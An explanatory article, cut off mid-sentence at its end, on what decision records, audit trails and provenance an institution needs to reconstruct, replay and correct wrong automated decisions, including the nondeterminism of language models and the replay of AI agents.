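# Decision records and the ability of institutions to correct automated decisions

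## What decision records are and what it takes to correct a decision

A decision record is the information an institution stores about a single decision when making that decision. Such records have become a practical concern because software now makes, or helps officials make, decisions about benefits, debts, grades and credit, and some of those decisions are wrong. To correct a wrong decision, an institution usually has to find out how it was made, and its ability to do this depends largely on what information it kept.

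An automated decision is a decision about a person or organisation that software makes, or that an official makes in reliance on software. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses this broad definition and includes cases where the official relies on the output only in part. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, applies its higher standards only to decisions that involve no human judgement and have legal or similarly significant effects. The broad definition is more useful for correcting errors, because a wrong figure does the same damage whether or not an official clicks to confirm it.

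The software can be simple. *Automated Decision Making* (2025) is guidance from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies. It defines automated systems to include programs that calculate a payment from a formula in legislation, machine learning, and tools that only gather facts, for instance by matching data from another source.

### Records, trails and explanations

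An invented case shows what records an institution might keep. Ana applies for a rent supplement. The scheme pays half the amount by which a person's monthly income falls below 2,000, so anyone earning 2,000 or more gets nothing. Ana earns 1,200, so she should receive 400 a month. But the agency's computer loads her employer's payroll file twice and adds the two payslips together, recording her income as 2,400. The software proposes a refusal and an official confirms it. The agency had advanced Ana 400 while her claim was pending. It now treats that advance as a debt, adds a penalty of 40 and notifies the city's housing office.

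The decision record for this refusal would contain the income figure of 2,400 and its source, the version of the rule in force that day, the official's confirmation, the result and the time. It has to describe what happened, not what the procedure manual prescribes. Cobbe and colleagues stress this because daily practice tends to drift from documented workflows. If the official confirmed the refusal without opening Ana's file, a record based on the manual would wrongly show that the official had checked it.

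In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) uses "decision record" more narrowly, to mean a record of how someone settled a question that no agreed rule could settle mechanically. Where a rule does settle the question, he considers an ordinary event log enough. The wider sense suits benefits and credit better because many decisions there, including Ana's, apply a fixed rule to a set of figures and still go wrong.

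An audit trail is a time-ordered series of records of what a system and its operators did and what they changed. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, gives several definitions, most of them based on reconstructing the sequence of events that led to a result. In Ana's case, the trail would show the payroll file arriving at 02:10, a time-out, the same file arriving again at 02:55, the calculation two days later, the official's click and the dispatch of the letter. The trail covers the whole system, so most of its entries have nothing to do with Ana. In practice, the two kinds of record overlap. For example, the Commonwealth Ombudsman also uses "audit trail" for the record of the steps in an individual decision.

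A narrative explanation describes, in words or simplified factors, why a decision came out as it did. Institutions usually produce it after the decision. Ana's letter might read, "We refused your claim because your income is above the limit." The Ombudsman wants statements of reasons in plain English and accepts that they can omit complex calculations, as long as the audit trail shows them. Officials may edit the statement to make it clearer, but users of the system should not be able to alter the audit trail.

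All three documents could be faithful to what happened, since the software did use 2,400, and 2,400 is above the limit. Whether a record is true (its fidelity) is separate from whether the decision was right, and Brandes points out that a good record of a wrong decision lets a reviewer find the error. Ana's letter would not help a reviewer much, but the decision record would show the wrong figure, and the audit trail would show where it came from.

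### Where the idea comes from

The expectation that institutions keep such material comes from both political theory and law. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or agency, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen can be effective in securing redress even though in many countries they cannot formally punish anyone. Under this definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it.

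A forum that judges conduct after the event needs evidence of that conduct, although Bovens's definition does not mention records. Cobbe and colleagues, who apply the definition to algorithms, conclude that organisations should record each stage of an automated process from its commissioning to its effects. Accountability and correction can still happen without each other. A parliament can force a minister to resign while the wrong debts remain in force, and an agency can refund everyone without any forum having judged its conduct.

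Courts have a similar practice. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a case about a highway through a Memphis park, the U.S. Supreme Court required review based on the full record before the Secretary of Transportation when he made his decision. The Court accepted that this record might not show which factors he had considered, and that the lower court might then have to ask for an explanation. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a case about the refusal of a bank charter, the Court likewise limited the trial court to the existing record, with testimony to expand on the reasons if necessary, and did not allow it to hear the matter afresh. A related rule restricts an agency's use of reasons it thinks of only after the decision.

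According to Cobbe and colleagues, English courts also review how a decision was made and mostly do not review its merits. This limits what we can learn about correction from the legal tradition. A court reviewing Ana's refusal could find that the agency relied on a false fact, but working out that she should have received 400 a month would normally remain the agency's job.

### The five steps of correction

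ASIC's *Consumer remediation* (2022) is the Australian financial regulator's guide for firms whose failures have cost their customers money. The process it describes divides into five steps, which also apply to public agencies with little change. The steps can overlap, and ASIC expects firms to return to earlier ones when new facts emerge.

Somebody first has to notice that something is wrong, which takes very little information. The sources ASIC lists are single complaints, trends across complaints, whistleblowers, file reviews, unusual patterns in data and approaches from regulators. Ana knows what she earns and can look up the limit, so even her uninformative letter might prompt a complaint. An analyst might also notice that incomes at one employer had doubled overnight.

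To find the cause, the institution then needs to know which inputs and which rule produced the result, and how those inputs reached the system. ASIC tells firms to ask why and how a failure happened as well as what happened, and warns that one failure can have several causes. In one of its examples, an insurer finds an error in the pricing algorithm for a single brand. When the regulator presses it to look further, the insurer finds pricing errors in other branded policies too, and the underlying causes include outdated computer systems.

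A complete record of Ana's decision does not identify the other people affected. To find them, the agency needs to search all its decisions for those that used the doubled payroll file. It can do this only if each record includes the provenance of its data, meaning where the data came from and what happened to it. The agency also has to determine when the fault was active.

The search has to look for cases with the same error, because the results alone can mislead. Suppose a colleague of Ana's earns 900. The system doubles this to 1,800 and awards the colleague 100 a month instead of 550. A search confined to refusals would miss this person. Another colleague earns 2,100, which the system doubles to 4,200, and is refused, but the correct income would also have led to a refusal. ASIC wants firms to search widely and to include affected customers without asking them to opt in.

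To work out the right outcome, the institution needs the correct inputs and the rule that applied on the relevant date. ASIC's guiding aim is to return people as closely as possible to the position they would have been in without the failure. Rules change, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies that process backdated decisions to keep earlier versions of their rules in a form the system can still run. The institution may not hold the correct inputs. The agency's record of Ana's decision contains 2,400, but the correct figure, 1,200, is on her payslip.

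The last step is to change the decision and undo its consequences. The agency replaces Ana's refusal with an award, treats the advance as her first payment, and cancels the debt and the penalty. The housing office also needs to know, or it may keep treating her as a debtor. These corrections require a record of what followed from the original decision. Cobbe and colleagues recommend logging the actions taken to carry out a decision, including any new processes it starts, because consequences can spread from one system to another.

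Changing a decision takes legal power as well as information. Some Australian laws allow an official to replace an automated decision with a new one. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026) asks officials who commission such laws to consider whether a person can then seek a review of the new decision on its merits.

### Reconstruct, replay, recompute, cancel

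Four different operations can go under the name of reworking a decision, and they have different requirements.

Reconstructing a decision means establishing from evidence how the institution reached it. The evidence can come from any source, including old program code, bank statements and staff members' memories. In Ana's case, reconstruction means discovering that the payroll file was entered twice.

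Replaying a decision means running the recorded inputs through the recorded rule or model to see whether they produce the same result. An income of 2,400 produces a refusal on every run. The match confirms that the record accounts for the result, but it does not show that 2,400 was the wrong income. A mismatch would suggest that the record is incomplete or false, or that the software has changed.

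Recomputing means working out the result that the correct inputs and the correct rule would have given. For Ana, that is half of 800, or 400 a month. Somebody can calculate this without knowing how the refusal came about, but they need to have her true income and know that her case needs another look.

Cancelling a decision means withdrawing it without working out what the right decision would have been. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's options for large errors range from suspending decisions, through reviewing and remaking them one by one, to large-scale waivers that quickly correct the effect of all of them. Cancellation suits some decisions better than others. If the agency cancels Ana's debt and penalty, she owes nothing and that part of the matter is settled, but cancelling the refusal leaves her with an undecided claim and still no supplement. Cancelling debts in bulk also releases people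 who did owe the money, which an agency may or may not find acceptable.

### Three strengths of the claim

It seems obvious that an institution cannot correct a decision it cannot reconstruct. The claim can mean at least three things, however, and they differ a good deal in strength:

- No correction is possible without reconstruction. If the agency cannot establish how it came to refuse Ana, it cannot put the refusal or its consequences right at all.
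- No accurate individual correction is possible without reconstruction. The agency may be able to do something for Ana, such as waive the debt, but it cannot give her the result she should have had.
- Correction without reconstruction is merely slower and dearer. The agency can still reach the right result for Ana, with more staff, more time and probably more letters asking for old payslips.

Each claim needs different evidence to test it. A single correction of a decision that nobody could reconstruct would refute the claim that correction is impossible. The claim about accuracy would fail if institutions had reached the right results for individuals from fresh evidence, but missing records make it harder to check whether those results were right. Testing the claim about cost requires comparing similar correction exercises with good and poor records.

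Missing records are common enough that regulators plan for them. In *Making it right* (2022), the regulator ASIC reports that some firms do not have sufficient records and tells them to give customers the benefit of the doubt. Public agencies have also lacked sufficient records, notably for Australian welfare debts affected by a faulty method of apportioning income before December 2020. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Income apportionment* covers these debts.

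Whether correction requires reconstruction also depends on what counts as correction. If cancelling a decision counts, anyone who thinks reconstruction is required has to explain why the agency could not simply waive Ana's debt. If only reaching the right result counts, that position is hard to distinguish from the narrower claim about accurate individual outcomes.

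## What a record must contain for a decision to be reworked

Each field in a decision record serves particular steps of correction. An agency that lacks a field can sometimes fill the gap from elsewhere, as with Ana's payslip, but it cannot take that step from the record alone. For Ana's refused rent supplement, the fields and the steps that depend on them look like this:

| Field | In Ana's record | What fails without it |
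|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Income of 2,400 | Finding the cause: the refusal makes no sense beside her true income of 1,200 |
| Source of each input | The payroll file that arrived at 02:10 and again at 02:55 | Finding everyone affected: the agency cannot search for other people in that file |
| Rule or model version | Half the shortfall below 2,000 | Working out the right outcome, if the rule has changed since |
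| Settings | Whether the import program accepts the same file twice | Finding the cause and dating the fault |
| Human steps and overrides | One official's confirmation | Finding the cause: nobody can tell why the check missed the error |
| Result | Refusal, 0 a month | Changing the decision: the agency cannot tell how far it was out |
| Authority | The section of the law and the official's power to decide | Changing the decision: it is unclear who may replace it |
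| Time | The dates of the income, the data load and the refusal | Finding everyone affected: the agency cannot match decisions to the period of the fault |
| Actions that followed | A debt of 400, a penalty of 40, a notice to the housing office | Undoing the consequences |

A record must keep the inputs as they stood on the day of the decision. Suppose a clerk finds Ana's payslip and replaces the recorded income of 2,400 with 1,200. Her file now shows a refusal next to an income that qualifies for 400 a month, with no trace of the doubled payroll file. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how financial firms vet merchants, recommends preserving the original source data and the original decision, then appending the corrected evidence, the reason for the correction and the new outcome. It also advises firms to restrict their reliance on the superseded figure, because the preserved error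 could otherwise end up in the next decision.

Settings are easy to overlook because they are often stored outside the program. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the recommendation code published by the social network X, which runs to roughly 615,000 lines. They found 13 points at which the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. For example, the code reduces the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. The published factor is 0.75, but X can override it in production, so a reader can tell that the system demotes these posts but not by how much. X presumably has the missing values, but an agency that archives its program and lets operators overwrite the settings will not have its own past values. When it examines its old decisions, it will be in much the same position as an outside auditor.

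For the human steps, a record must contain more than a note that a review took place. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes of a review: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error (as Ana's official did), needlessly changes a correct output, or escalates an ambiguous case. The words "human review completed" would fit all four, so the paper recommends recording the reviewer's action, its time, a reason code and any later correction.

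A demonstration record in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), about a faulty ventilation unit, includes most of this. The software at first favoured a sensor fault, with a score of 0.91 against 0.84 for a faulty linkage. The reviewer rejected one argument because its source excluded that unit's serial number, added a note that replacing the sensor had not solved the problem, and authorised the linkage diagnosis. The record lists these steps in order, with a reason for each. It also gives the scoring rule, its settings, a reference to a saved copy of the evidence, and the scores before and after the review. A later reader can see that the reviewer's changes lowered the sensor-fault score to −1.02 and can ask whether those changes were justified.

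The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants the audit trail to establish authority by starting with the power in the legislation and showing who may exercise it. The trail should also show who created and modified a document, what they changed, who made the final decision, and when each of these things happened. If the official who refused Ana's claim had no power to do so, the agency may have to make a first valid decision instead of correcting an existing one.

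These fields tend to be stored in separate systems. Solozobov's *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed more than 25 logging formats and found none that combines a model's output, rule evaluations, links to other systems and governance information such as overrides. His own format combines them in ten required fields, though he chose the criteria on which it outperforms the others. He accepts that for a pure machine-learning system it records the authorisation around the model's output but not the model's reasoning. An agency without a single format can still join its separate logs if they share a case number or another identifier.

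### The two dates

A record must show when each fact was true and when the institution learned of it. *Temporal Patterns* (Fowler, 2005), a guide for software designers, illustrates this with a pay rise that the payroll office hears about late.

The payroll system shows an employee's rate as $100 a day from 1 January, and the office pays him at that rate on 25 February. On 15 March it learns that his rate had gone up to $211 on 15 February. It makes up the difference in the payroll run of 26 March. On 4 April it learns that the figure of $211 was also wrong and that the rate since 15 February has been $255. The answer to the question "What was his rate on 25 February?" therefore depends on when somebody asks it:

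| Date of the question | Rate on 25 February, as then known |
|---|---|
| 25 February | $100 |
| 15 March | $211 |
| 4 April | $255 |

The correction on 26 March added $111 for each day at the new rate, and the correction after 4 April has to add another $44. If the system had kept only the latest rate, it would show a gap of $155 between that rate and the February payment, and someone relying on that figure could easily pay the $111 twice.

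The same problem arises with benefits. Suppose one of Ana's neighbours gets a pay rise on 15 February and reports it on 15 March. The agency's payment of 25 February was too high, but it was correct given what the agency knew. A reviewer who has both dates can tell this case from a software fault. If the record shows only the date of the rise, the agency seems to have ignored a wage it already knew about, and a search for faulty decisions would also return every late report.

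Databases that track both dates for every fact are complicated to build, so Fowler often prefers to store a detailed trace of a calculation when the system performs it, and to put both dates on every entry in the audit log. The trace is enough to explain how the system calculated a payment, but to recompute the payment, the agency also needs the facts as it now knows them.

### Records from before the decision

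Some errors leave no sign in any decision record. Suppose a programmer had entered the income limit for the rent supplement as 1,800 instead of 2,000. Ana's record would show her true income of 1,200, the current version of the rule and an award of 300, and every replay would give 300. A reviewer would have to compare the program with the law to discover that she was underpaid by 100, and would need the instructions the programmer received to explain the error.

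In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues proposed reviewability, a framework that includes records of this kind. They divide automated decision-making into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. At each stage, an organisation should work out who may have to account to whom, and keep the records needed to do so.

Commissioning includes defining the problem, assessing impacts and procuring the system. The relevant records include board minutes, specifications and contracts. Contracts matter because an agency may depend on its supplier for information about how the system works. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party had supplied it and its workings were protected intellectual property. They recommend arrangements that let the buyer audit suppliers or compel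 them to provide information.

Model building involves collecting and preparing data, then training and testing the model. Developers make choices at this stage that a reviewer can't see in any individual record. They may use school grades as a stand-in for a student's success, or decide how to fill in missing values. If they fill in missing incomes badly, each affected person's record will still contain a plausible income. A reviewer who knows how the developers filled in the missing values can look for everyone whose income was missing.

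The decision record belongs under decision-making, which covers deployment, the use of the system in individual cases and the consequences. Investigation covers audits and disclosures. An agency that keeps its old audit reports and records of the repairs that followed can tell whether somebody found the same fault before and when a fix took effect.

The framework comes from English administrative law, under which an official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A court can check whether an official did this without knowing what the official was thinking. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can likewise examine the choice of factors, the training data and the inputs without understanding a model's inner workings. They also warn that incomplete records can lead a reviewer to the wrong part of the process. In the case of the mistyped limit, an agency with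 good logs and no specifications might well spend weeks looking for a fault in its data. The framework helps an agency decide what to keep, but Cobbe and colleagues leave record formats to later work.

### Provenance as a graph

PROV is a standard format for the history of data, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) describes the three kinds of element that make up this history. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a figure. An activity happens over time, using entities and generating new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity. Arrows between the elements point back in time, from a result to whatever produced it.

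A loan decision shows how this works. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, built a fictitious lender together with the UK's data protection regulator. The lender's model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. The system rejects applications above 50 per cent and approves those at 20 per cent or below. A loan officer decides the rest, although in the demonstration software simulates the officer. Suppose the model estimates 35 per cent for one applicant, relying partly on a credit agency's report, and the officer refuses the loan. The graph then reads backwards from the refusal:

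- An arrow leads from the refusal, an entity, to the officer's review, the activity that generated it.
- From the review, one arrow leads to the officer and from there to the lender, on whose behalf the officer acted. Two more lead to the things the review used, which are the application and the estimate of 35 per cent.
- From the estimate, an arrow leads to the automated assessment that generated it, and from there to the application, the credit report and the version of the model.
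- From the credit report, an arrow leads to the agency that supplied it.

Activities can also have start and end times. In a graph fragment from PLEAD's *Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions*, a bank's assessment of credit application 42 starts at 23:29:14 on 21 June 2021 and ends 19 seconds later.

Following the arrows helps to find the cause of an error. Gil and Miles describe a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart and traces the chart back to a government dataset, a list of regions and the employee who compiled it. Following them in reverse helps to find everyone affected. If the credit report was wrong, the lender can look up each estimate that used it and each decision that used those estimates. Ana's agency could trace the doubled payroll file forward in the same way.

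As Solozobov notes, PROV's vocabulary has no terms for the motives behind an action, and the inside of a machine-learning model remains a single unexplained step. A graph also contains only the links that developers have programmed their systems to produce. Huynh and colleagues identified thirteen types of question that people might ask about a loan decision, eight about the applicant and five about the institution, including how the lender chose its thresholds. A graph that begins with the application does not record that choice, so the lender would have to extend the graph back to the commissioning stage or keep those records separately. The same group later described software that turns such graphs into written explanations in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022).

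### Ten questions for a record

A record can have a complete set of fields and links and still contain useless entries. Brandes therefore calls a record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader who has only the record and the items it cites do four things. The reader must be able to explain why the institution assigned a status, such as "refused" or "released", and to bound the status, meaning to see what others may rely on it for. The reader must also be able to re-derive the decision, or see exactly why that is impossible, and to challenge the decision.

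Brandes argues from these four uses that a record must answer ten questions. He tests each question by imagining a record that answers only the other nine and asking whether any of the uses fails. If the record does not identify the rule, for instance, nobody can re-derive the decision.

Brandes then applied the questions to a format he had not designed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services that restrict content or accounts to give users a statement of reasons. Online platforms also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them in mid-November 2026. He graded what the database format's 35 fields can hold, and then what 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms, contained. In the stricter count, only a specific fact about the item is a full answer to the first, third and fifth questions.

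| Question | Database format | Full answers in 25 statements | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the claim, and who made it? | In part | 7 | 1 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Not at all | 0 | 0 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | In full | 7 | 1 |
| Who or what decided? | In full | 25 | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | In full | 7 | 1 |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | In full | 25 | 25 |
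| What does the status not establish? | In part | 0 | 0 |
| What must stay true for the status to hold? | Not at all | 1 | 0 |
| Can someone re-derive the decision? | Not at all | 0 | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Not at all | 0 | 0 |

The format covers four questions in full, two in part and four not at all. Only the public version leaves out the route for challenges. The Act requires that information in the statement sent to the user, which makes the omission less alarming, but Brandes did not examine the statements that users received.

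The real statements explain less than the format allows. The format has a field for why the content falls under the rule, but 18 of the 25 statements have no free text explaining this, and on the stricter reading 24 have none. One platform rejected a photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue", which passes the looser test, but a reviewer cannot tell from it what was wrong with the picture. The only statement that passes both tests concerns a browser extension that requested two named permissions it did not use. Another statement has the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. In another, the platform explained that it did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that it could upload the form.

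### What a machine can check

These entries got past the database because software can check only the form of a record. Brandes separates four properties that people easily confuse:

- Conformance means that the record has the right form: the required fields exist, they are not empty and they agree with one another. Software can check this.
- Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which takes a reader to judge.
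- Fidelity, the truth of the record, takes evidence from outside the record to check.
- Merits concern whether the decision was right.

To show how little a check of form can catch, Brandes wrote three records about invented decisions and made 164 copies, each with one defect. In 51 copies he deleted a required section, in 60 he emptied a field that answers one of the ten questions, in 23 he deleted a field required for the type of decision recorded, and in 30 he broke a link between fields, for example by citing evidence that the record does not list. He then ran schema validation, a routine check that a file has the prescribed sections and types of data. It caught all 51 deleted sections and none of the other 113 defects. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty.

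We cannot tell from these figures how many defects schema validation would catch in practice, because Brandes chose how many defects of each type to create and knew that his schema allowed empty text. Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but he had written those checks to catch them.

Two other records he constructed are more informative. In one, he falsified the account of a decision on how to label an item in a dataset, rewriting a dissenting vote as agreement. The record passed all four checks and read well, so only a separate log from the labelling platform could have exposed the change. Hash chains, which make later changes to a log detectable, would not help if the original entry was false.

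The second record accurately described a mistake. The rule was to flag changes to a clinical trial's registered outcome made after enrolment began, but the system flagged a change made before the trial started. This record also passed the checks, but a reader who applies the stated rule to the recorded dates will see that the flag is wrong.

The evidence for the whole approach is thin. Brandes alone wrote the schema, the three records, the checks and the defects. A language model coded the 25 real statements and Brandes checked its grades, but no independent person repeated the coding, and 23 of the statements came from one day. Nobody has tested whether readers correct more errors when they have a sufficient record. The list also has a gap that matters for correction, because its ten questions don't cover what the institution did as a result of the decision. A record could contain answers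 to all ten and still not show that the housing office had received notice of Ana's debt.

### The case against recording everything

Cobbe and colleagues take seriously the objection that a list of fields this long would require an institution to record everything. Storing that much is often impractical, and reviewers who face too much material may not find what they need. Detailed records about people can also reveal private matters if they leak, and police or surveillance agencies may want access to them. The people most exposed are often those with the most decisions on file, such as benefit claimants.

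They reply that records should be selective. A record should be relevant to the accounts somebody may have to give, accurate, proportionate to the scrutiny it will need, and comprehensible to the people who will use it. Solozobov proposes a similarly selective approach with three levels of recording: basic time data for every decision, a sample of fuller records for decisions that exceed some threshold, and complete evidence for high-stakes decisions.

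Selection works well for explaining how a system behaves, since a sample may be enough, but less well for correction, because the agency has to find and repay each person. If Ana's agency had kept incomes for only one claim in ten, it might have discovered the doubled payroll file without being able to tell whose payments were wrong. Selection also requires somebody to predict which details will matter, and few people would probably have thought to record that a payroll file arrived at 02:55.

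The agency can reduce the conflict by storing the payroll file once and putting its identifier in each decision record. This takes little space and avoids spreading copies of everyone's income across the system. The identifier is useful only while the file exists, and duties to delete personal data may limit how long the agency can keep it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests that agencies collect the minimum data necessary and log who has viewed private material.

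## Running an automated decision again

Replay is easiest with a program that applies fixed rules. Ana's refusal will come out the same in ten years if the agency has kept the inputs, the program and its settings. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading software, points out that financial supervisors have long assumed that once a firm has validated a version of an algorithm, the same inputs will give the same result until somebody makes a controlled change. In practice this assumption often fails, sometimes for simple reasons.

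### Lost data and changed models

The source data may have changed since the original decision. Suppose the agency's program does not store Ana's income but looks it up in the payroll database on each run. After a clerk removes the duplicate payslip, the database shows 1,200 and a rerun awards her 400 a month. That is the right amount, but the rerun has not reproduced the original decision, and somebody who sees only the two results cannot tell whether the data or the program changed. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes a live rerun, in which the software fetches its data again, from a controlled replay, in which the tester supplies saved data. Testing the old decision requires a controlled replay.

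When developers retrain a machine-learning model, they lose the old version unless they keep a copy. The copy has to include more than the model file. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) lists the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the steps that prepare the data, the definitions of the input variables, the versions of the training data, the random seeds and the behaviour of the hardware. If an agency archived the weights but not the code that fills in missing incomes, it could rerun the original model on different inputs from those used in the original decision.

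An institution that wants to run a decision again may not know which model to use. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that organisations often cannot establish which version was live when something went wrong. In their invented example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank had first released the chatbot to only some customers and had updated it since, so the date of the conversation may not be enough to identify the version. To run the conversation again, the bank also needs the prompt templates, the generation settings and the state of the switches that controlled the release.

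Many institutions rent a model that runs on the supplier's computers, so they have no copy to archive. If the supplier retires the model, they can no longer rerun past decisions. The supplier can also update the model without announcing it. The AI company Cohere warns in its documentation that updates "under the hood" may stop a previously repeatable request from producing the same answer. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a partial remedy, a "system fingerprint" that changes when OpenAI alters the configuration behind a model. An older guide, OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, says to expect such changes a few times a year. A customer who stores the fingerprint with each decision can later see that the system has changed, but cannot get the old system back. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says that answers can vary even when the fingerprint stays the same.

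### Chance and rounding

Language models also involve chance. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible token and normally draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. Users can limit the randomness by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the software always take the top token. They can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, so that the draws repeat.

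Suppliers do not always offer these controls. According to Anthropic's release notes, its models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a user changes the temperature from its default. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a customer complained that OpenAI had marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of another.

Removing chance still leaves the arithmetic. Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add can affect the total. In the most common format, double precision:

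- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Suppose a lender adds up three risk scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and refuses anyone whose total is above 0.6. If a computer adds the scores in that order, rounding errors can make the total slightly more than 0.6, and the applicant is refused. If it adds them in reverse order, the total is 0.6 and the applicant gets the loan. This affects only applicants right at the cut-off, and the lender could prevent this particular difference by rounding the total to four decimal places before comparing it.

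The differences accumulate in longer calculations. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adding eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals. An ordinary benefits program rarely has this problem because it adds its figures in the same order every time. A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and their order can vary from one run to the next.

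### Language models at temperature 0

Thinking Machines measured the effect on an open model, Qwen3-235B, by entering "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so once two answers differ, they tend to differ more as they continue.

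Thinking Machines found that a language model on a shared server can give different answers to the same input mainly because the number of requests from other users varies. The server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. With a small batch, it may split each long sum among several processing units to keep them busy, and with a large batch it can give each unit whole sums. The order of addition therefore depends on the batch size, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. A common earlier explanation, that graphics processors finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, was mostly wrong, because a processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets the same result every time. To replay an answer exactly on such a server, an institution would need to know how busy the server was when it produced the answer,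 which suppliers are unlikely to disclose.

Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the arithmetic routines to add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without the fix, 55 seconds with the first version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built this approach into SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, and the developers of vLLM, a similar program, adopted it too. Work in 2026 has mostly tried to make it faster. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow down every other request in the same batch and cut the server's total output by 56 per cent, which may explain why operators use this mode mainly for debugging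 and verification. The paper proposes generating text the fast way, then checking it and redoing any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the requests so that the model always receives them in the same shape.

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes the shape only for requests that need to be repeatable. This added less than 1 per cent to the running time of ordinary batching in one set of tests, and took less than half as long as vLLM's repeatable mode. The paper also reports that changing the batch can affect a model's actions as well as its wording. In 2 of 188 test queries, it led the model to call a different function or to call the same one with different details. On one type of processor, a standard routine also gave varying results even when the server handled a single request at a time. In one run, a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another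 token ahead of it. Disabling the routine stopped the variation.

An agency can therefore replay a language model exactly, but only under narrow conditions. Qi and colleagues guarantee the same output when the hardware, software versions and batch size stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of processors can change a model's answers. To replay a three-year-old decision this way, an agency would probably need to keep the old machines as well as the old model.

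### Replaying an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, calls other software to carry it out and uses the result to choose the next step. One decision can involve dozens of model outputs and database searches, any of which may differ when the agent runs again. Khatchadourian examined 2,957 runs on invented financial cases. In one set, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, handled each of 50 data errors three times. It reached the same recorded decision all three times in 84 per cent of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26 per cent. For a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that refers a case to a human.

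The test program's own records were poor. It recorded "quarantine" by default when it could not read the agent's answer, so some of the agreement may not reflect what the model decided. It also rewrote the logs of cases in which the decision varied, which a reviewer would most want to examine, and left the tools' outputs blank.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) treats running an agent again as a new experiment, not a reproduction of the old run. The usual remedy is to store the output of every step that cannot be repeated and rerun only the rest. The system described in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) does this by storing each response from a model or tool under a code calculated from the request. If the software makes the same request during a replay, it receives the stored response instead of contacting the model or tool again.

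Suppose Ana's agency had used an agent to decide her claim in five steps:

| Step | Original run | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent looks up Ana's income | 2,400 | Use the stored figure |
| 2. A language model reads her scanned lease | "Sole tenant" | Use the stored answer |
| 3. A program applies the rule | 0 a month | Run again: 0 a month |
| 4. The model chooses whether to refuse, request a payslip or ask an official | Refuse | Use the stored answer |
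| 5. A program prepares the decision and sets the deadline for an appeal | Refusal, with a deadline in 28 days | Run again with the original date: same refusal and deadline |

The replay matches. It also detects changes in the two steps that the agency runs again. If somebody has since raised the income limit to 2,500, step 3 now gives 50 a month. In the strict mode of Nakajima's system, the replay stops and reports this as the first difference. In the permissive mode, it continues, but the request in step 4 now contains 50 instead of 0. No stored answer matches that request, so the software queries the model again, and from then on the agency is making a new decision.

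This works only if the record is complete. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets four conditions for its own version of the method:

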